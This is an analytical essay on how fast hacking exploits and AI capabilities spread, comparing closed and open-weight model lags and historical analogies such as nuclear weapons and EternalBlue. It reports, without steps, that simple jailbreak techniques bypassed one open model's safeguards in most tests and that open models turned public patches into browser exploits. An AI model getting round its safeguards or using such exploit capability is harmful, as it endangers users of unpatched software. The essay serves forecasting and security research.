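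Anthropic reported 23,019 findings from Project Glasswing, but Garrity could trace only 126 to published CVE entries, and attackers had used one of those. He concluded that the danger had been overhyped relative to the evidence. However, at an exploitation rate of 1.4%, one would expect fewer than two exploited flaws among 126, so finding only one is weak evidence for his conclusion. Most of the findings were not yet public, and nobody knows what attackers would do with them.

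Counting who found a flaw also doesn't show who wrote the exploit. If a criminal used an AI model to attack a flaw that a person discovered, that case would not be among the 14. Kutscher wrote that Mandiant did not consider 2025 the year when breaches were the direct result of AI, and that most still came from human and systemic failures. Garrity's figures end in June 2026, when few people had access to the most capable models for this work.

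### How long a secret exploit stays secret

The best evidence on undisclosed exploits is a RAND Corporation study, *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon, 2017), which covers 207 exploits from 2002 to 2016. On average, 6.9 years passed between the private discovery of a flaw and its public disclosure. In any one year, the chance that someone else would find and disclose the same flaw was about 5.7%.

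A holder with 100 such exploits would therefore lose about six to rediscovery in the first year. If the rate stayed constant, outsiders would have found and disclosed a third of them after seven years and 44% after ten. RAND's researchers concluded that keeping flaws secret could be reasonable for a government that wants to attack others as well as defend itself, because disclosing them would deprive its rivals of few exploits.

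The two RAND figures don't fit a single constant risk. An average life of 6.9 years would imply that about 14% of the flaws became public each year, more than twice the rediscovery rate. One possible reason is that flaws can also become public in other ways, for example when a victim notices an attack. The risk may also change as a flaw ages. Some exploits were still secret when the records ended, so the average depends on an estimate of how much longer they would last.

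RAND's 5.7% rediscovery rate counts only flaws that the second finder disclosed. If a rival agency found the same flaw and also kept it secret, RAND's researchers usually could not have known. The rate is therefore closer to a minimum for how often someone else finds a secret flaw.

The study also can't show whether this kind of spread has accelerated, because it gives one average for the whole period. Its records end in 2016, when people did most of the searching for flaws. If many people now use similar AI tools to search the same programs, they may find the same flaws more often. That would shorten the life of a secret exploit even if attackers worked no faster after a flaw was disclosed.

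### EternalBlue

Theft can end a secret much faster than rediscovery can. EternalBlue was an exploit for Microsoft Windows that the US National Security Agency had reportedly used for more than five years. Microsoft released a patch on 14 March 2017. On 14 April, a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published the exploit, and on 12 May the WannaCry attack used it to spread worldwide, disabling computers in British hospitals and many other places. The United States and Britain later blamed North Korea for the attack.

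Four weeks after the leak, North Korea, a much poorer state, was using a capability that had belonged to one of the best-funded agencies in the world. Its attackers did not have to find the flaw or develop the exploit from scratch. Nuclear weapons are much harder to pass on, as Libya's unused enrichment equipment showed.

EternalBlue also shows how much the measured time to exploit depends on which events are chosen. WannaCry came 28 days after the leak and 59 days after the patch, but the first use by anyone came more than five years before the patch, which gives a negative lag. One such case among Mandiant's 138 flaws of 2023 would have lowered the mean by about 13 days. The Clock would have discarded it, because its rules remove any lag below −180 days as a probable error. That rule may be sensible for cleaning data, but it also removes the flaws that were exploited in secret for longest.

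Less famous exploits have also reached several groups soon after becoming public. Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* describes a flaw in Microsoft's SharePoint software that at least two groups exploited before Microsoft released its patches in late July 2025. Three more groups exploited it afterwards. It is not clear whether the first two shared the exploit or found the flaw separately. The difference matters for a forecast because sharing depends on relationships between groups, while separate discovery depends on how hard the flaw is to find.

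Criminals also pass on access to networks they have already broken into. Mandiant found that the median time before a second group received access fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025. Much of that fall may be because groups now often install a partner's malware during the first break-in instead of advertising access on underground forums. The 22-second figure is a poor guide to how fast a new exploit would reach a group without such a partner.

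Forecasting how long a secret hacking capability will stay exclusive to its holder therefore requires separate estimates for rediscovery and theft. RAND's 5.7% rate is a rough minimum for rediscovery and does not include theft. Rediscovery usually exposes one exploit at a time, but a thief can take a whole collection, as the Shadow Brokers did, so the losses are not independent and a large stockpile offers little protection. The chance of theft depends on how well the holder guards the code and how many people can reach it.

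## AI models and other software that can be copied

North Korea could use EternalBlue within a month of its leak because a stolen copy of a program works as well as the original. Copying software costs almost nothing, and nobody can recall a copy once it is public. Secret software can spread when its holder releases it, someone steals it, a rival builds an equivalent, or an equivalent becomes cheap enough for many more people to afford.

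When software is released or stolen, everyone can get it almost immediately. The timing depends on a decision or a security failure, which no curve fitted to earlier products can predict. The pace at which others rebuild the software and costs fall is more regular, and most forecasts of how fast AI will spread rely on it.

### Encryption under export controls

In the 1990s the United States classed strong encryption software as a munition and required a licence to export it. In 1991 the programmer Phil Zimmermann gave away PGP, a program for encrypting email, and copies soon reached other countries over the internet. Federal investigators spent three years examining whether he had broken the export rules, then dropped the case in 1996. The rules did not cover printed books, so PGP's publishers later sold its source code on paper, and volunteers in Europe scanned the pages back into a working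 program.

The controls had more effect on ordinary commercial products. Netscape's web browser used 128-bit keys in its American version but only 40-bit keys in its foreign version. Each bit doubles the number of possible keys, so the American version had 2^88 times as many. In 1995 a researcher in France used idle computers to find one of the short keys in eight days. The government lifted most of the restrictions in 2000. Strong encryption therefore reached people abroad who went looking for it almost immediately, but it took about nine years from PGP's release to become routine in standard products. The time it took to spread depends on which of these is chosen as the end event.

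Encryption is an imperfect analogue for AI. Its main methods have been public since the 1970s, and anyone with the source code for PGP, an encryption program, could build the working program. A rival with a published description of an AI model still needs the weights, the billions of numbers that training produces, to run it. Training can cost millions of dollars.

### Rebuilding GPT-2 and GPT-3

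OpenAI announced the language model GPT-2 in February 2019 but withheld the largest version, citing the risk of misuse. In August, six months after the announcement, two recent graduates of Brown University published their own version, which they had trained with about $50,000 of cloud computing. OpenAI released the original in November, nine months after the announcement.

GPT-3 took longer to spread. OpenAI described it in May 2020 and sold access to it, but never published the weights. DeepMind finished training a larger model, Gopher, in December 2020 and did not announce it for another year. Meta offered researchers the weights of a model comparable to GPT-3 in May 2022. The lag was about seven months if measured to when a rival secretly had such a model, and two years if measured to when outsiders could obtain one.

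Ben Cottier studied the spread of GPT-3-like models in 2022 and concluded that the main obstacle was access to computing power, followed by expertise. The computing obstacle was already shrinking. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2025) reports that training GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million in cloud computing, and that two years later the company Mosaic claimed to match its performance for a tenth of the price.

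### How far behind open-weight models are

Researchers now usually measure the spread of AI by the frontier lag, the time from when a model first reaches a capability to when an open-weight model first matches it.

The research group Epoch AI merges scores from many benchmarks into one index. For each day, it takes the best open-weight model available and counts back to the last date on which the best closed model was not significantly better. This gap averaged four months from January to May 2026. In October 2025, Epoch AI had estimated that the gap had averaged three months since January 2023.

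CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, treats models like students sitting an exam. It gives each model an ability θ and each question a difficulty δ, and chooses the values that best fit the results under this formula:

chance of a correct answer = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

In May 2026 CAISI reported that V4 Pro, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, performed about as well as OpenAI's GPT-5, which was eight months older. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that GLM-5.2, a Chinese model from June 2026, was level with an American model from December 2025 overall and with one from February 2026 on hacking.

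*How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) measures GLM-5.2's lag from the earliest date on which any closed model had scored as high, using scores from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Lee and Barry, 2026) uses Epoch AI's index of hacking benchmarks for Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3. Britain's AI Security Institute has since updated its own hacking estimate in *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), which compares an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI with a closed model from June.

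| Source | Date | What it compares | Lag, months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | October 2025 | Best open and closed models on a general index, average since 2023 | 3 |
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | The same, average for January to May 2026 | 4 (6 under a stricter rule) |
| CAISI | May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro in five subjects | 8 |
| yaroslavvb | June 2026 | GLM-5.2 on the Artificial Analysis index | 3.4 |
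| AISI | July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro on hacking | 4–7 |
| CAISI | July 2026 | GLM-5.2 overall | 6 |
| CAISI | July 2026 | GLM-5.2 on hacking | 4 |
| Lee and Barry | October 2026 | GLM-5.3 on hacking | 6–7 |
| AISI | December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro on simulated network attacks | about 5 |

### Why the estimates differ

The estimated lag can change by half a year depending on the benchmarks used. V4 Pro was about two months behind on the benchmarks DeepSeek reported, compared with eight on CAISI's. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a lag of 8 to 10 months on those with private questions and 4 to 6 months on public ones. Epoch AI thinks this may be because developers of open-weight models tune them harder for public benchmarks.

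Moonshot's Kimi K3 had a similar reception in July 2026. The day after its launch, *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) reported that it beat OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 of the 35 benchmarks that Moonshot published. A week later, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (UK AISI and CAISI, 2026) rated it well below the leading models on hacking.

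Epoch AI's four-month estimate also depends on a lenient statistical rule. The group recalculates its index many times from random resamples of the benchmark scores, and counts an open-weight model as matching a closed one if it scores higher in at least 5% of the resamples. Requiring the open-weight model to have a higher actual score raises the average lag to six months. Under the lenient rule, noisier scores shorten the measured lag because they make it harder to show that the closed model is better. The average gap in points supports the longer estimate. Open-weight models were 8 points behind, and Epoch AI finds that the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, so the lag is 8/14 × 12, or about 7 months.

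CAISI and Epoch AI also measure the lag from different dates. CAISI's comparison starts from the closed model's release, while Epoch AI's method starts from the day a better model overtook it. GPT-5 came out in August 2025 and apparently stayed at or near the top of Epoch AI's index until Google released Gemini 3 Pro in November. An open-weight model that matched GPT-5 in late April 2026 would therefore be more than eight months behind by CAISI's measure but only about five months behind by Epoch AI's.

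The start event matters too, because companies often announce a model before they release it. OpenAI announced o3 in December 2024 and released it in April 2025. In July 2025 Alibaba published an open-weight Qwen3 model that scored 1.5 points lower than o3 on Epoch AI's index, well within the margin of error. Based on the scores Epoch AI lists, the first open-weight model to beat o3 outright seems to be Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, from January 2026.

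| Start event | Months until Qwen3, a statistical tie | Months until Kimi K2.5, a higher score |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI announces o3, December 2024 | 7 | 13 |
| OpenAI releases o3, April 2025 | 3 | 9 |

The lag for o3 therefore ranges from 3 to 13 months. Counting from the day o3 first worked inside OpenAI would make the lag longer, but outsiders rarely know such dates. Epoch AI also notes that leading companies do not always release their most capable models, so the published lags may understate the true gap.

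Another drawback of comparing an open-weight model with the newest closed model it can match is that this gives the shortest available delay. Suppose closed models score 50 in January and 60 in March, and an open-weight model scores 60 in July, when the previous best open-weight score was 45. The reported lag is four months, but people worried about what a score of 50 makes possible had six months before an open-weight model reached that score.

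### From published weights to competent use

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026 but held back the weights for two weeks of safety work, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that the company then released them under a licence with few restrictions. Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October and its weights in November. Using the release of the weights as the end event, rather than the announcement, therefore lengthens these lags by between two weeks and two months.

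Few people could run such models at home. GLM-5.3 has 320 billion parameters, which would take up about 160 gigabytes even if compressed to four bits each, several times the memory of a top gaming card. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes an August 2025 finding that models small enough for a consumer graphics card match the leading models within a year. That figure is better for a technology that must run offline on a personal computer, but an attacker can also rent computing power. AISI estimated that one long simulated attack, at the developers' advertised prices, cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $85 with the older closed models it resembled.

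Competent use also depends on how often the model has to succeed. The simulated attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. By July 2026, the open-weight model Kimi K3 had completed it, but in only one of ten attempts. UK AISI and CAISI report that the best closed models completed it in six or seven out of ten. The simulated network had no active defenders, so even a model that reliably completed the attack there might still fail against a well-defended company.

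By October, skilled users could write exploits for the Firefox browser with GLM-5.3. Ament, Edelman and colleagues (2026), in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, used it on security fixes that were already public but had not yet reached users. The model turned them into working exploits for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. These researchers test AI models for a living, and the laboratory trial with novices gives reason to doubt that untrained people would do as well.

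### Whether the lag is shrinking

The two Brown graduates took six months to match GPT-2 in 2019. Open-weight models then took about two years to match GPT-3, and they now take roughly four to eight months to match the leading models. The long delay after GPT-3 may have been the exception, because GPT-3 was so expensive to train for the time.

Open models' lag has shown no clear trend since 2023. Epoch AI's estimate of the average lag rose from three months to four. Brand and Lambert (2026), in *Latest open artifacts (#21)*, summarised CAISI's May results as showing a gap that was growing over time. According to *How far behind are open models?*, the gap was smallest around January 2025, when DeepSeek released its R1 model. But AISI found that the lag in hacking had narrowed from 6 to 10 months for most of 2025 to 4 to 7 months by July 2026, and its December update reported that the lag had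 stayed about the same since then. These changes are no larger than the differences between estimates from different methods.

A longer comparison has its own problem because each benchmark can distinguish only models from a particular era, as *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) points out. The best open and closed models both score near the maximum on an old test, which hides any lag between them. Early models all score near zero on a new test, so their order is mostly noise.

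Part of the variation is real, because the lag grows by a day each day until somebody publishes a better open-weight model, and then it drops, sometimes suddenly. In the model card for *GLM-5.3*, Z.ai wrote that the model had the same base as GLM-5.2, which was only two months older, and that every gain came from later stages of training. It still more than doubled GLM-5.2's results on exploitation benchmarks, an ability that Z.ai said had developed faster than it expected. The lag since 2023 is better described as erratic than as shrinking or steady.

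### Cheaper computing helps the leaders too

Pilz and colleagues explain why the lag between leading AI developers and others need not shrink as computing gets cheaper. Better chips and algorithms reduce the cost of training a model to a fixed level, so more developers can reach it. They call this the access effect. The same improvements let every developer train a better model for the same money, which they call the performance effect. The leaders use it to move ahead while others reach the leaders' previous level.

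A simple calculation shows how the two effects offset each other. Suppose that a dollar buys g times as much effective training each year, and that budgets stay fixed. A developer with 1/r of the leader's budget reaches the leader's present level after:

delay in years = ln(r) / ln(g)

The tenfold fall in GPT-3's cost over two years implies that g, the factor by which cost falls each year, is about 3.2. A developer with a tenth of the leader's budget would reach the leader's current level in two years, and one with a hundredth would take four. This delay stays constant even though the cost of reaching any given level of capability keeps falling. It shrinks only if efficiency improves faster or the budgets become more equal.

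Open-weight developers have caught up much faster than the formula predicts. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about 11 times as much computing to train GPT-5 as Moonshot used for Kimi K2.5, which came out less than six months later and scored within two points of GPT-5. For that difference in computing, the formula predicts a delay of just over two years. Efficiency alone could explain the result only if g were about 170, which is hard to believe even allowing for the speculative estimate for GPT-5. More likely, followers get help that the formula leaves out. Pilz and colleagues assume for simplicity that developers have access only to models they train themselves, but a developer can also train on the output of a rival's model (distillation) or start from weights that someone else has published.

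The leaders' advantage can also disappear if performance on a task has a ceiling. Pilz and colleagues give the example of recognising handwritten digits, which software could do with over 99% accuracy by the early 2000s. After that, better models added little, and others could catch up. Attackers also may not need the best model if a fixed level of skill is enough to hack into a hospital's computers. Leaders can use their stronger models for defence, but Pilz and colleagues warn that some capabilities may favour the attacker even then.

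The cost of using a model is falling even faster than the cost of training one. In September 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year, or by half roughly every three months. If that rate applied to the Firefox exploits, their price would fall from $1,000 to about $77 after one year and $6 after two. But the rate varies a lot between tasks. In Epoch AI's example, the cost of scoring 75% on a hard science test fell 750-fold in under 18 months, from about 30 cents a question to 0.04 cents, compared with 47-fold at the average rate.

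### The adaptation buffer

A temporary lead can still be useful. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Toner proposes treating the gap between the leading models and widely available ones as an adaptation buffer, a limited time in which people know what attackers will soon be able to do and can prepare. She argues that trying to stop the spread indefinitely would fail. Governments can realistically track the most advanced models at any moment, because training them takes huge computing clusters, but restricting a fixed capability, such as helping a novice attack a power grid, gets harder as its cost falls. Toner compares this to a world where a nuclear bomb needed less uranium every year, until inspectors had to monitor anyone who owned enough soil.

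Toner counts the buffer from when people can clearly foresee a capability, which may be before anyone has demonstrated it. Better forecasts can therefore lengthen the buffer, as can delaying release. She suggests using the time to help infrastructure operators improve their security, build defensive tools and plan for recovery after a major attack. She concedes that the buffer may be too short, for instance if a new technique suddenly improved models that were already public. The jump from GLM-5.2 to GLM-5.3 came close to this, since it needed no new base model.

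Some defenders lose part of the buffer waiting for help. Ee and Kraprayoon (2026) point out in *Beyond Glasswing* that hospitals, utilities and port authorities often lack the staff to use a powerful model even if they have access to one. Before they can benefit, someone has to decide which of them to help, turn the model into a tool that suits their systems, and install it. Ee and Kraprayoon want governments to pay for this work, because security companies have little reason to build products for such small and scattered customers.

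### Forecasts for Mythos-level hacking

Anthropic gave its Glasswing partners access to Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, and people soon began to forecast when freely available models would match it. By December there was enough evidence to check some of these forecasts.

Anthropic researchers thought the first model to match Mythos Preview had arrived by September. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) wrote that models with similar capabilities had "now arrived", and that simple techniques bypassed GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of tests. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, but Lee and Barry's measurement is less favourable to GLM-5.3. Counting their lag of 6 to 7 months back from the August announcement puts GLM-5.3 level with the leading models of January or February, before the April version of Mythos Preview existed.

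The evidence for Kimi K3.1 Pro is stronger. AISI found that it performed comparably to Claude Mythos 5 on three new simulated networks, though neither model completed the hardest one. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) describes Mythos 5 as modestly better at hacking than Mythos Preview. The buffer therefore lasted just under five months if GLM-5.3's weights ended it, and about seven if Kimi K3.1 Pro's did.

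Two forecasts based on the usual lag, with earlier AI models as the reference class, were close to the November result. In April, the post *I suspect OpenAI and Google would have been responsible* treated Mythos as a test of whether open models were really 6 to 9 months behind. If they were, an open model would match Mythos between October 2026 and January 2027. Ee and Kraprayoon's estimate of a lag of about eight months points to early December.

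An anonymous tracker, *How long until Mythos-level capability is generally available?*, gave an 85% chance of full parity by the end of 2026. It extrapolated from lags that had fallen from 440 days to 106. A lag of 106 days would have ended on 22 July. Kimi K3, released that month, failed to take full control of the target in any of 41 exploit-writing tasks, while the leading models did so in about 20. The end-of-2026 deadline has not quite passed. The tracker's method, *The Metric*, requires parity in reasoning and software engineering as well as hacking.

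A more elaborate forecast would have been less accurate. Epoch AI estimated in June that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend in exploit development (range 3 to 13). If open-weight models had stayed 4 to 7 months behind the trend, they would have matched Mythos Preview between March and June 2027. Even combining the lowest values from both ranges gives November 2026. Open-weight developers apparently reproduced the jump instead of waiting for the trend to catch up with it. AISI had warned in July that its estimate of the lag could not be used to predict whether they would. Differences between the tests may also explain part of the mismatch, since Epoch AI measured mostly exploit development and AISI's December result covers attacks on whole networks.

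It is too early to score Anthropic's June forecast of 6 to 12 months, which runs until June 2027. Anthropic said in September that the first equivalent had arrived sooner than the range suggested, but the forecast was about many companies, not one or two.

Some claims were premature or too vague to check. Uren (2026) argued in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, published in June, that freely available models had already closed the gap. Two weeks later, CAISI reported that GLM-5.2, the best of them, scored 21% on a test of exploit development, compared with 57% for Mythos Preview. *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (Axios, 2026) reported that officials from the Five Eyes intelligence alliance had warned, also in June, that models that would dramatically accelerate cyber threats were only months away. A wave of critical flaw disclosures followed in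 October, which some people called Black October. Lambert (2026) wrote in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* that the cyber risks of AI models started to materialise with these disclosures. The officials hadn't specified what event would fulfil their warning, so whether this one did is a matter of opinion.

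## How the cases differ, and how choosing among them decides the forecast

Forecasters who used earlier AI models as their reference class came close to the date when an open-weight model matched Claude Mythos Preview at hacking. If they had used another technology, they could have predicted anything from April 2026, when Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, to 2043.

### Seven cases side by side

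The table compares the seven cases by features that plausibly affect how fast a technology spreads. In the end-event column, "access" means possessing the technology or, for an online service, being able to use it.

| Case | Scarce materials | Hands-on skill | Cost of copying | Demand | Legal control | End event | Typical time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | Plutonium or enriched uranium | High | Very high | Few states | Strict, and tighter over time | Competent use | 7 years for early projects, 17 for later ones |
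| Chemical weapons | Few, for an industrial state | Medium | Medium | Some states, very few groups | Ban since 1997 | Access (a stockpile) | 5.5 years |
| Laboratory biotechnology | Few | Often high | Falling | Wide among biologists | Light for most techniques | Competent use, usually with a teacher | 13 years |
| Civilian technologies across countries | Varies | Low for users | Price of an import | Wide | Light | Access (arrival in a country) | 14 years for most inventions of 1950–1973 |
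| Consumer products | None for buyers | Low | Retail price, or nothing | Wide | Light | Access (owning or trying) | 7 years from 10% to 90% of eventual buyers |
| Disclosed software flaws | None | Varies with the flaw | Almost nothing | Criminals and states | Attacks are illegal, but copying is hard to stop | Access (public exploit code) | 2 days |
| AI models | Advanced chips, mainly for training | Low | Millions to train, almost nothing to copy | Very wide | Limits on chip exports, few on models | Access (downloadable weights) | 4–8 months |

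The longest time in the last column is about 3,100 times the shortest. Much of that range comes from the choice of end event. The exploits in RAND's data stayed secret for 6.9 years on average, so exploits look about as slow as the early nuclear projects if their spread is measured from private discovery to public disclosure. Laboratory techniques take about one year to spread instead of 13 if the end event is a second laboratory repeating the work.

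Seven cases are too few to show statistically which features matter most. A formula with a constant and one coefficient for each of the six features has seven adjustable numbers, so it could normally fit the times for all seven cases exactly, even if those times were random. The argument for using a particular row therefore has to rest on how people would copy the technology in question.

There may be more than one way to copy a technology. A company that wants its own leading AI model needs scarce chips and a large budget, so its position is somewhat like that of a state starting a nuclear programme. Someone who downloads published weights is in much the same position as a criminal who finds exploit code online. A forecaster has to say whether the holder will publish the weights before deciding which row AI belongs in.

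### How cherry-picking happens

The times in the next table all come from real cases. The cases on the left suggest that dangerous technologies spread faster and faster, and those on the right suggest the opposite.

| Speeding up | Time | Slowing down | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nerve agents (1936) to a cult's first lethal attack | 58 years | French phosgene shells (1916) to similar German shells | 1 month |
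| Molecular cloning (1973) to low-skill use | 13 years | American atomic bomb (1945) to the Soviet one | 4 years |
| CRISPR (2012) to low-skill use | 4 years | Successful nuclear projects launched since 1970 | 17 years |
| Leak of EternalBlue (2017) to the WannaCry attack | 28 days | Zinc-finger gene editing (2001) to low-skill use | At least 17 years |

A forecaster can choose a skewed set of cases without meaning to. People think first of famous cases, and a technology often becomes famous because it spread quickly. CRISPR is much better known than zinc fingers, and ChatGPT is better known than the many chatbots that hardly anyone used. A forecaster who picks cases from memory will therefore tend to conclude that technologies spread fast.

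An analyst who already knows how fast each technology spread can also find a plausible reason to prefer one case to another. In forecasting how soon amateurs will be able to use a new gene-editing tool, someone who expects rapid spread can choose CRISPR because it is the most recent, while someone who expects slow spread can choose zinc fingers because they were the first of their kind. One check is to include every case that fits the stated reason. If the reason for choosing a case is that it is a gene editor, then all three tools in the biotechnology study qualify, including the two with no record of low-skill use. An analyst who drops those two needs a second reason, and should be suspicious if they thought of it only after seeing the dates.

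The end date of a series can reverse the conclusion drawn from it. A history of nuclear weapons that ends in 1964 shows a new nuclear state about every five years, but one that ends in 2026 finishes with twenty years in which none appeared. A chemical weapons series that ends in 1989 stops at 14 possessors, amid many warnings of more to come, but by 2010 there were four.

Using different end events for different cases is harder to notice, because each date is correct by itself. On the left side of the table, the nerve-agent and EternalBlue rows end in an attack, while the two biotechnology rows end when people with little training can use the technique. The start events differ as well. If we counted from EternalBlue's first secret use instead of its leak, its spread would appear slower than CRISPR's, and the last step of the apparent acceleration would disappear.

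### The dispute over the nuclear analogy

People often disagree about whether AI resembles nuclear weapons because they are comparing different features. Klyman and Piliero (2024), in *AI and the A-bomb*, think the differences matter more than the similarities. Their chart lists ten features the two technologies share, including catastrophic risk, military uses and arms races. Another ten apply only to AI, including that private companies lead its development, that it is often openly available and that it is becoming much cheaper.

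The chart lists as many similarities as differences, but they are not equally relevant to a forecast of speed. Knowing that both technologies could cause a catastrophe does little to help estimate how long an imitator would need. Openness, falling cost and the number of developers, all listed as differences, affect speed directly. However, Klyman and Piliero's text discusses a similarity that also affects speed and is missing from the chart. Both technologies need scarce physical inputs, bomb-grade material for nuclear weapons and advanced chips for AI.

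Klyman and Piliero also point out that a nuclear programme has to take a visible step to make weapons. A country can run power reactors without enriching uranium to bomb grade or extracting plutonium, so inspectors know what to look for. No such step separates peaceful AI from harmful AI, because the same model can help design medicines or poisons. Control of AI is also more dispersed, with companies producing 51 notable machine-learning models in 2023 and governments producing two.

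*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Their authors usually justify the comparison by the scale of the possible harm, the strategic importance of both technologies and their origins in scientific breakthroughs. Hatz argues that critics of the analogy overlook several uses that don't require the two to be closely alike. Nuclear history supplies concepts, such as deterrence, and warnings, such as the failure of the Baruch Plan. The United States proposed that plan to put atomic energy under international control, but the Soviet Union saw it as an attempt to preserve American dominance. Because serious people once proposed something so ambitious, equally ambitious ideas for AI are easier to discuss.

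This is a good answer to critics who want to drop the comparison altogether, but it doesn't justify using the analogy to forecast timing. A failed treaty can offer lessons even if AI is nothing like uranium, whereas a forecast that AI will take as long to spread as the bomb did is useful only if similar obstacles slow the people trying to copy AI.

Some of the works that Hatz reviews do address speed, and not all of them suggest slow spread. In a 2022 study of the Manhattan Project, Toby Ord described how Soviet spies got past its security. He concluded that even with secrecy as tight as at Los Alamos, the main ideas behind powerful AI would leak and rivals would stay close behind. Another group compared control of chips with control of uranium, but warned that chips are harder to detect and that nothing in nuclear history corresponds to the release of a model's weights. The nuclear record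 can support a forecast of four years or of several decades, depending on whether the analyst uses the Soviet Union or other countries as the reference class.

The political scientist Michael Horowitz argued in *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (2018) that AI is more like electricity or the internal combustion engine than a weapon, because it makes many other technologies possible. Inventions of the late nineteenth century took about 50 years to reach the average country, so a forecaster who based the timing on this comparison would expect AI to take even longer to spread than the bomb took to reach the countries that built it later.

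Horowitz expected military AI to spread quickly if armed forces could adapt civilian software, and slowly if the important uses came from defence research or needed more computing power than most countries could afford. These conditions are more useful than either analogy because a forecaster can check them.

### Battleships, carriers and stealth fighters

None of the seven cases covers major conventional weapons, although armed forces have been copying one another's for centuries. In *The Diffusion of Military Power*, Horowitz (2010) proposed adoption-capacity theory to explain which innovations spread. Under this theory, an adopter needs the money to pay for an innovation and the ability to change how its organisation works. The more money or organisational change an innovation requires, the fewer adopters it will have.

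Aircraft carriers demand a lot of both. Britain invented them in 1918, but the Royal Navy, the world's best at using battleships, at first wanted carriers mainly to launch spotter planes for them. Although Britain possessed carriers first, the American and Japanese navies got further in using them competently, turning the carrier into a mobile airfield and changing naval warfare. According to Strategic Studies Quarterly's review of *The Diffusion of Military Power*, most countries have since preferred to counter carriers with submarines and anti-ship missiles. An average delay calculated only from the navies that adopted carriers would leave out most countries, which will probably never adopt them.

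The theory also covers non-state groups. Suicide bombing requires an organisation to change a great deal. Horowitz uses this to explain why older, previously successful groups, such as the Provisional IRA and the Basque group ETA, did not adopt it, while al-Qaeda did. A forecaster might therefore be wrong to start with the most experienced groups when predicting which ones will adopt a new weapon.

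The theory is harder to apply to nuclear weapons. Horowitz classes them as expensive but organisationally easy to adopt, and expects them to become accessible to more states as knowledge spreads and costs fall. Hymans blames the delays on bad management rather than a lack of money. The two views can be partly reconciled, because Horowitz is asking how far an army must change the way it fights, while Hymans is asking whether a government can leave its scientists alone. Even so, a forecaster could defensibly rate the organisational difficulty of nuclear weapons as either low or high, and would get a different forecast from each rating.

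Gilli and Gilli (2018), in *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet*, argue that the most advanced weapons have become harder to copy. They think weapons have grown so much more complex since the late nineteenth century that this outweighs the help imitators get from global trade and better communications. They compare two rivalries. Germany had a battleship of the new type in service in 1909, three years after Britain's HMS *Dreadnought*. China's J-20 stealth fighter entered service in 2017, about 12 years after the American F-22, and Gilli and Gilli thought China was still struggling to match American jets.

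In an essay for War on the Rocks, Gilli and Gilli add that much of the know-how behind such weapons is tacit. They quote the former US defence secretary Ashton Carter and his co-authors: "what cannot be written down can hardly be stolen." The laboratory trial in which most novices failed to clone DNA without a teacher gives this some support, though from a very different field.

Two rivalries are a small sample for a claim about more than a century. A critique in The Diplomat, *From the Dreadnought to Modern Stealth* (2019), also objected that Gilli and Gilli said little about the arms trade, through which a country can get a weapon without learning to make it. It added that governments sign treaties against proliferation because technical barriers alone aren't high enough. Gilli and Gilli replied in *China's Rise and Modern Military Technology* (2019), which opens by asking which historical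 analogies suit China. By then the debate had shifted from whether imitation had slowed to which reference class to use.

If their account is right, adding stealth fighters to the record weakens any general claim that technologies now spread faster. The main evidence for that claim comes from goods that companies wanted to sell and software that people can copy, and stealth fighters are neither.

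### Armed drones

Armed drones have spread much further than nuclear weapons. For years only a few countries flew the larger kind, which can stay in the air for many hours and carry missiles. The United States and Israel dominated the market and used that position to limit sales. According to Drone Wars UK's *Armed Drone Proliferation* (2025), 48 states operated these larger drones by March 2025. That is a quarter of UN members, compared with the 5% that have ever built a nuclear weapon.

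Most of those states could buy armed drones instead of copying them. Fortune's *These Countries Have Armed Drones* (2016) reported that Nigeria, Pakistan and Iraq were flying Chinese models, which came with fewer restrictions than American ones. Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates had reportedly bought Chinese drones too, after arms-control rules kept them from buying American ones. Turkey then became the leading exporter and was the first supplier to 23 of the 48.

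The spread of armed drones is better evidence about causes than a comparison between bombs and televisions, because the technology stayed roughly the same while the supply changed. Sales rose when new sellers entered the market, though the new sellers may not account for the whole increase, because demand probably also rose after governments saw armed drones used to win battles. The number of years since the invention explains very little. A forecaster who looked only at American exports would have expected armed drones to spread slowly, and would have been wrong because China and Turkey decided to sell them.

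Transfers of military drones to Africa show how much the choice of period can matter. CNAS (2024) recorded 84 transfers between 1995 and September 2023, 51 of them after the start of 2020. It reports a rise from roughly two transfers a year to nearly 13, but its totals imply a steeper rise, from 1.3 a year to about 14.

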